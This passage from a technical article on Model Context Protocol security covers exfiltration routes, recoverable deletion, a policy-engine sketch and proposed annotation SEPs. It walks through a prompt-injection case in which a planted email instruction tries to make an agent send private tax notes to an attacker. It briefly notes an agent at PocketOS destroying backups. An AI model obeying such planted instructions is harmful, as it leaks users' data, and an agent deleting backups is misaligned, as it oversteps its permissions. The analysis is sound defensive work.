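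A remote server is harder to limit because it runs on someone else's network. Once the host has sent it the contents of a note, no rule on the user's side can stop the server's operator from passing them on. The practical protection is to withhold private data from unreviewed servers.

The host's display can also leak data. Willison points out that the web address of an image the host loads, or of a link it offers the user to click, can carry stolen data. An administrator who has removed every tool that can send data out therefore still needs to check how the host displays the model's answers.

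Willison reports that vendors fixed almost all the attacks he had collected, usually by closing the route the data left by. This suggests that this route is the easiest condition to remove for a company that controls the whole product. Users who assemble their own set of MCP servers have no such company to close it for them.

### Recoverable deletion

The underlying service can make deletion reversible, for example by moving deleted notes to a bin for 30 days. Notes can then be recovered even if every earlier check fails, including when a user approves the wrong deletion out of habit. MCP doesn't require reversible deletion. The Security Best Practices page lists irrecoverable data loss as a risk of local servers, but the countermeasures it gives are consent and sandboxing, not backups.

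The agent must not be able to empty the bin, because it could then destroy the backups too, as an agent did at PocketOS. A notebook service should require a separate credential for permanent deletion and give the agent no tool for it. It should also keep old versions of notes, because an agent can destroy a note by overwriting its text.

Recoverable deletion can also reduce prompts. If every deleted note goes to a bin that the agent can't empty, a host could reasonably run `delete_note` without asking the user. This approach helps little with email, where a short delay before sending is about the most a service can offer.

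### A rule for the whole session

A policy engine is a program that checks each tool call against written rules before the call goes ahead. It can run in the host or in a gateway between the host and its servers. The Model Context Protocol maintainers suggest using tool annotations as one of several inputs to the engine. These hints then don't have to be perfectly reliable, because the engine can compare them with other information. For example, it could treat a tool as able to send data if its arguments include a recipient, even if the server sets `openWorldHint: false`.

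A useful rule, based on a reader's comment that the maintainers quote, is that after any tool has returned outside content, every tool that can send data needs approval. A server can't apply this rule by itself. It doesn't see calls to other servers, and the Model Context Protocol tools page forbids it to change its tool list as a side effect of earlier requests. The host or gateway has to remember what the session has read:

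```python
# ability is "return_outside_text" or "send_data"
def may(tool, ability):
    if (tool, ability) in reviewed:
        return reviewed[tool, ability]
    if trusted(tool.server):
        return tool.annotations.get("openWorldHint", True)
    return True

def before_call(tool, session):
    if session.has_outside_text and may(tool, "send_data"):
        return "ask the user"
    return usual_rule(tool)

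# runs before the model sees the result
def after_call(tool, session):
    if may(tool, "return_outside_text"):
        session.has_outside_text = True
```

The engine first looks for a label from the organisation's own review, then for a hint from a trusted server, and otherwise assumes the worst case. It needs the review because the current hints are too coarse. `openWorldHint` doesn't distinguish between reading outside data and sending data out, though some proposals would add separate labels. A notebook server's developer can also honestly label `list_notes` as closed-world even when the notes contain planted instructions, as they did in the injection experiment.

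Suppose the user asks for a summary of today's emails and for the date of the tax deadline, and one email contains the planted instruction. A reviewer has labelled the notebook tools as unable to send data and free of outside text.

| Call | What the engine does |
|---|---|
| `list_notes` | Lets it run |
| `search_emails` | Lets it run, then records that the session contains outside text |
| `web_search` for "tax filing deadline" | Asks, because the search terms leave the company |
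| `read_note` for "tax records 2025" | Lets it run, because the rule doesn't restrict reading |
| `send_email` to the attacker's address | Asks, and shows the address and the text |

The question about the web search is unnecessary, and an agent that handles email all day would cause many like it. An administrator could reduce them by exempting specific destinations, such as the company's own search service or the user's own address. Narrowing the rule so that it applies only after the session has also read private data wouldn't help here, because the emails are themselves private data.

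The rule still depends on someone reading a prompt, so in an overnight job the engine should refuse the call. Willison is sceptical of products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep trying until one succeeds. The rule has the advantage of not needing to recognise attacks, but it fails if a reviewer mislabels a tool or if the agent can bypass the engine, such as through a shell built into the host. Willison advises people who combine tools to avoid having all three conditions at once. For example, a user could handle email in one session without the notebook, and work on the notebook in another without email or web access.

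Separate sessions can still affect each other through stored data. If the agent saves a summary of the stranger's email as a note, the summary may include the planted instruction, and the agent would treat the note as the user's own text in a later session. The engine should therefore also record which notes an agent wrote after reading outside content, and treat those notes as outside content when an agent reads them again.

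## Proposed changes to the protocol

A rule such as "ask before data leaves the company" only works if the host can identify which tools can send data, and MCP's four hints don't include that information. An organisation can add its own labels, but it has to write them for every server it uses. Several proposals would add more detailed labels to the protocol. Others would let a host check what a particular call will do, notify a server that a person has approved a call, or help a host handle a payment whose confirmation never arrives.

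### Status of the proposals

Most changes to MCP begin as a SEP (Specification Enhancement Proposal), a design document submitted on GitHub. Under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, a SEP becomes a draft once it has a sponsor, someone willing to review it. The core maintainers then decide whether to accept it, and they require a working prototype. The SEP becomes final when the specification text and any required tests are complete.

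| Proposal | Gap it would close | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-1913, trust and sensitivity | Hosts can't tell which data is private or comes from outsiders | Draft |
| SEP-1984, governance and user experience | Organisations want more labels than the four hints | Draft |
| SEP-1487 (`trustedHint`), SEP-1560 (`secretHint`), SEP-1561 (`unsafeOutputHint`) | No labels for trust, secrets or dangerous output | No sponsor in March 2026 |
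| `sensitiveHint`, `egressHint`, `reversibleHint` | No labels on tools for private data, outward transfer or undo | Suggestions |
| SEP-1862, tool resolution | Fixed hints can't describe a tool whose effect depends on its arguments | Draft since February 2026 |
| Declaration of human approval by the host | Servers can't see whether the host asked anyone | Suggestion in a research paper |
| Contracts about effects | Hosts can't tell whether a call took effect, or how to undo it | Argument in a research paper |

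None of these proposals is part of the protocol. In late November 2026, the official index of the Model Context Protocol listed none of the numbered ones, although it included dozens of final proposals. The three without a sponsor may no longer be active. Their numbers suggest that their authors submitted them around September 2025, and the maintainers close proposals as dormant after 180 days without a sponsor. An author can revive a dormant proposal by finding a sponsor.

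The next revision of the Model Context Protocol is due on 30 March 2027, and proposals have to be final about two and a half months earlier. As of late November, that left the drafts about seven weeks to pass formal review and have their specification text written. The following release, in September 2027, seems more realistic for any that succeed.

The Tool Annotations Interest Group discusses the proposals together because a host would have to combine their labels. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April 2026, lists four active drafts: SEP-1862, SEP-1913, SEP-1984 and SEP-2417. The last concerns model preferences for tools, which seem to have little to do with consent. The group can recommend changes but can't make them or sponsor a SEP, though it can start a working group that sponsors one.

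Its two facilitators, Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, also wrote SEP-1913, so they will compare their own proposal with the others. Under his GitHub name, SamMorrowDrums (2025), Morrow also proposed the method in *SEP-1862* for asking about a call in advance.

### Richer labels for tools and data

SEP-1913 grew out of problems GitHub and OpenAI had running MCP in production. Its main difference from the existing hints is that a server could label the results of a call as well as the tool. A summary by SamMorrowDrums lists labels for sensitive data, private data, outside content and suspected malicious activity, along with a record of where the data came from.

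Suppose `search_emails` returns two messages from colleagues and one from a stranger. With the current hints, the mail server can only mark the whole tool as one that deals with the outside world. Under SEP-1913, the server could label only the stranger's message. The host could then withhold that message from the model, or let the model read it and ask the user before any later call that sends data out.

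Labels on results would also help with a closed-world tool such as `list_notes`. If the notebook server has a record that one note contains text copied from a stranger's email, it could label that note.

SEP-1913 would also attach labels to requests and carry them from one call to the next. For example, after the model has read a private note, the host could mark a `send_email` request as containing private data, and the mail server could refuse to send the email outside the company. But the host can't reliably identify which of the model's sentences draw on the note. To be safe, it would have to label everything the model writes afterwards, and in a long session nearly every call would be labeled.

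In *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, kapil8811 submitted a prototype Python library for SEP-1913 to an experimental repository. The library divides sensitive data into kinds such as health, financial and login data, and adds labels for where data comes from, where it goes and how severe a call's outcome could be. These categories are finer than the true-or-false hints in Morrow's summary, so the vocabulary doesn't seem settled.

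The other suggested labels are simpler, and the table gives a plausible response to each. The meanings of the last three are inferred from their names.

| Label | Meaning | What the host could do |
|---|---|---|
| `sensitiveHint` | The tool reads or returns data such as credentials or financial records | Record that the session contains private data |
| `egressHint` | The tool can send data out, for example by email or upload | Ask before the call if the session contains private data or outside text |
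| `reversibleHint` | Someone can undo the tool's effect | Skip the prompt, or offer an "undo" button afterwards |
| `secretHint` | The tool handles secrets | Hide the values in prompts and logs |
| `unsafeOutputHint` | The output may contain harmful text | Treat the session as containing outside text |
| `trustedHint` | The tool or its output is trustworthy | Nothing, unless the host already trusts the server |

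`egressHint` would be the most useful of these for a policy engine, because it would distinguish a tool that publishes a web page from one that only downloads it, which `openWorldHint` can't do. `reversibleHint` would let a host distinguish moving a note to a bin from erasing it, which it can't do now.

A host can't rely on `trustedHint` from an unknown server, because the hint is only that server's claim about itself or its output. `unsafeOutputHint` is a warning, so a host can act on it regardless of which server sends it. Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends a similar label, `untrustedContentHint`, in its security guidance for WebMCP, which lets websites offer tools to agents.

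A host's behavior under SEP-1984 is harder to describe. Jonathan Hefner, an MCP maintainer, wrote about an early draft that it was "not clear to me exactly how a client would behave differently". Governance labels could still help a company decide which tools to put on its allowlist, but the company would make that decision before any call, and the host wouldn't need to understand the labels.

### Asking about a call before making it

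An `execute_sql` tool can both read notes and delete them, so an honest author has to annotate it as destructive, and a cautious host asks the user about every harmless query. SEP-1862 would let the client send the server the intended arguments first. The request uses a new method, `tools/resolve`:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/resolve",
  "params": {
    "name": "execute_sql",
    "arguments": { "query": "SELECT title FROM notes" }
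  }
}
```

The server would return the tool's definition with hints for this one query, shortened here:

```json
{
  "tool": {
    "name": "execute_sql",
    "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true, "destructiveHint": false }
  }
}
```

For a `DELETE` query, it would return `readOnlyHint: false` and `destructiveHint: true`. The host could then run the first query without a prompt and ask about the second. Hosts that don't support the new method would keep using the fixed hints, which would still describe the worst case. A host that wouldn't prompt anyway, perhaps because the user has chosen "always allow", could skip the extra request.

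The server is better placed than the host to classify a query. It can detect, for instance, that a `SELECT` calls a stored function that deletes rows. It can also check whether `write_file` would overwrite an existing file, although another program could create the file between the check and the call.

The answer is still an annotation, so a host should rely on it to skip a prompt only if the host trusts the server. It is also harder to audit than a fixed hint. A reviewer can check `readOnlyHint` on `search_notes` once and store a fingerprint of the definition, but can't check in advance every answer a server might give. A malicious server could answer correctly throughout a review and give a false answer only for the call it is meant to run without the user's approval.

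The `tools/resolve` request could also expose private data. If an injected instruction makes the model copy the tax records into a web search, the request would deliver them to the search server before any prompt appeared. Hosts would need to send these requests only to servers already allowed to receive the data, or leave out arguments that don't affect the classification. In Morrow's example, a tool called `manage_files` receives only `"action": "read"`.

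Connor Peet of Microsoft liked the proposal but pointed out a problem with returning the whole definition. If the returned input schema differs from the original, the arguments the model has just written may no longer be valid. Morrow chose to return the whole definition so that one request could later cover other questions, such as which permissions a call needs. GitHub could then ask for access to private repositories only when a call involves one.

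### Telling the server that a person has approved

If every destructive tool without its own approval channel failed closed, servers in 14.4% of host and tool pairs would block a call that the user had already approved. Yao and colleagues therefore suggest a capability that lets a host declare that it obtains human approval. Servers would then need to refuse only when nobody had been asked to approve the call.

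At best, the declaration would reduce refusals from 79.4% of all pairs to 65.0%. In the pairs still refused, the host hasn't asked a person, so the server's author intended the refusal. The declaration could also spare users of VS Code and Codex CLI from confirming the same deletion twice, the complaint that led the QGIS developers to turn off their confirmation.

Since July 2026, the Model Context Protocol has had a suitable place for such a declaration. Clients send their capabilities with every request, and these now include a field for optional extensions. With an invented extension name, a declaration could look like this:

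```json
"io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {
  "extensions": {
    "com.example/human-approval": { "thisCall": true }
  }
}
```

The declaration would have to describe the individual call. A general statement that "this host asks for approval" would give the server false information when Crush runs overnight without a user, or when someone has clicked "always allow" for the tool.

The server would also have to rely on the host's declaration, just as a host now has to rely on a server's annotations. A false declaration would stop the server from asking the user, which is worse than the unnecessary question or refusal that a missing one would cause. An SDK user who is tired of refusals could set `thisCall` to true permanently, much as a server author might set `readOnlyHint: true` to stop complaints about prompts. The server can't easily accept declarations only from reputable hosts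 either, because the client supplies its own name in the request's metadata.

This is less damaging than it sounds, because a server that uses elicitation already relies on the host to report the user's answer truthfully. In both cases the host's code writes the message, so a manipulated model in an honest host can't forge it. However, the server would no longer control what the user is asked. A host might have asked "Allow `delete_notes`?" without having access to the fact that 412 notes matched. A server could reasonably accept the declaration for a single note and still ask its own question about a large deletion. For anything that must not depend on trusting the host, it would still need its own approval page.

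### Contracts about effects

A user's approval can also go wrong after the call. Suppose the user approves one call to `pay_invoice`, and the connection breaks before the result arrives. The payment may or may not have gone through. Trofimov and Novikov show that each obvious response is wrong in one of the two cases:

| What the host does next | If the payment went through | If it didn't |
|---|---|---|
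| Repeats the call | The user pays twice | The user pays once, as intended |
| Assumes success | The user has paid once, as intended | The invoice remains unpaid |
| Issues a refund | The refund cancels the payment | The user receives a refund for a payment that never happened |

In the top-left case, the user approved one payment but made two. The July revision makes it harder for a server to prevent a duplicate payment by itself. When a response stream breaks, the client has to send the request again under a new ID, so the server can't use the ID to recognise the repeat.

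The existing hint doesn't solve the problem. If the author honestly sets `idempotentHint: false`, the host knows that repeating the call could cause a second payment, but it still can't find out whether the first one succeeded. Trofimov and Novikov argue that tools need contracts, meaning standard promises that a host can rely on in any tool. For a payment, three would help:

- **Deduplication.** The host gives the payment its own key and sends the same key if it repeats the call. The server recognises the key and returns the original result without paying again.
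- **Outcome status.** The host can ask whether the payment with that key went through.
- **Compensation.** The server offers a refund that first checks whether there is a payment to return.

A developer can build all of this into a tool today, for example with a `payment_key` argument, but the host then has to support each tool's method separately. Trofimov and Novikov examined eight ways effects can go wrong and concluded that the current annotations can't fully express what a host would need to prevent any of them. MCP's tasks extension covers part of the second promise by giving the host a handle for checking on a long-running job. The host can still lose the connection before it receives the handle, and cancelling a task doesn't undo its effects.

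If a server's contract includes deduplication but the server doesn't perform it, a host will repeat payments more readily than before. That guarantee is at least easy to test, since an auditor can send the same key twice with a test account and count the payments.

### Five questions for a new annotation

In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol maintainers published five tentative questions for judging proposed annotations. They have deliberately kept the set of annotations small. An earlier proposed `taskHint`, for example, ended up in a separate field because it described how a tool runs rather than how it behaves. The table applies the questions to two proposals.

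| Question | Label for outside content in a result (SEP-1913) | `reversibleHint` |
|---|---|---|
| What would a client do differently? | Ask before later calls that send data out | Skip the prompt for a deletion |
| Does it need trust to be useful? | No for a warning, yes for an assurance that the content is safe | Yes |
| Could `_meta`, the field for custom metadata, handle it? | Only where one organisation runs both sides | Only where one organisation runs both sides |
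| Does it help with combinations of tools? | Yes, this is its main purpose | Very little |
| Is it a hint or a contract? | Mostly a hint | Closer to a contract |

The last question matters most. The maintainers ask whether a label is useful only if it is true. If so, the proposal is for a contract, which belongs in the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime. A warning about outside content is useful even if some servers omit it, because the host becomes more careful whenever it appears. But if a host deletes a note without asking because of `reversibleHint: true`, and the server has no bin, the user loses the note. A compensation contract would also specify how to restore the note and how long the user has to do so, which the label leaves out.

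By the same test, the host's declaration of approval is also a contract, since a server that relies on a false one deletes data without anyone's consent. Applied strictly, though, the test would exclude `readOnlyHint`, one of MCP's most useful existing hints. The maintainers' own example of a use for `readOnlyHint: true` is skipping a confirmation dialog, which is safe only if the hint is true. The test works better as a question about how much harm a wrong label could do.

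### Whether more labels would make users safer

Critics of richer annotations object that more labels from an unverified source add no security. A server can misstate `reversibleHint` as easily as `readOnlyHint`, and reviewers raised the same doubt about the original hints. The maintainers largely agree. They advise developers to base safety guarantees on deterministic controls, and they note that no label makes a model resist a planted instruction.

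The case for richer labels depends on servers the host has reason to trust. A company that runs its own notebook and mail servers isn't worried about deliberately false labels. It wants to show users prompts such as "this sends private data outside the company" and have its policy engine identify the calls they apply to. Accurate labels would make both possible and could also reduce the number of prompts. Even an unknown server's labels have some value when they are warnings.

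Each position is right about some servers, but the evidence on existing hints suggests that new ones would spread slowly. Many tools have no annotations, and most hosts do nothing different when a tool has a destructive hint. If every host asked for approval unless a tool was annotated as safe, that would close most of the approval gap that Yao and colleagues measured, without any new hints. To prevent accidental or injected deletions, hosts should therefore change this default before the protocol adds any new label. Data theft is different because the current hints don't identify the tools that can send data out.

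A company that controls both its host and its servers can put a label such as `com.example/can-send-data` in a tool's `_meta` field and program its host to read it, without waiting for a SEP. The maintainers encourage authors to try ideas this way first and report results from real use. Other companies' hosts will ignore the label, so a trial can show whether it improves prompts and policies inside one organisation, but not whether the developers of widely used hosts would adopt it.
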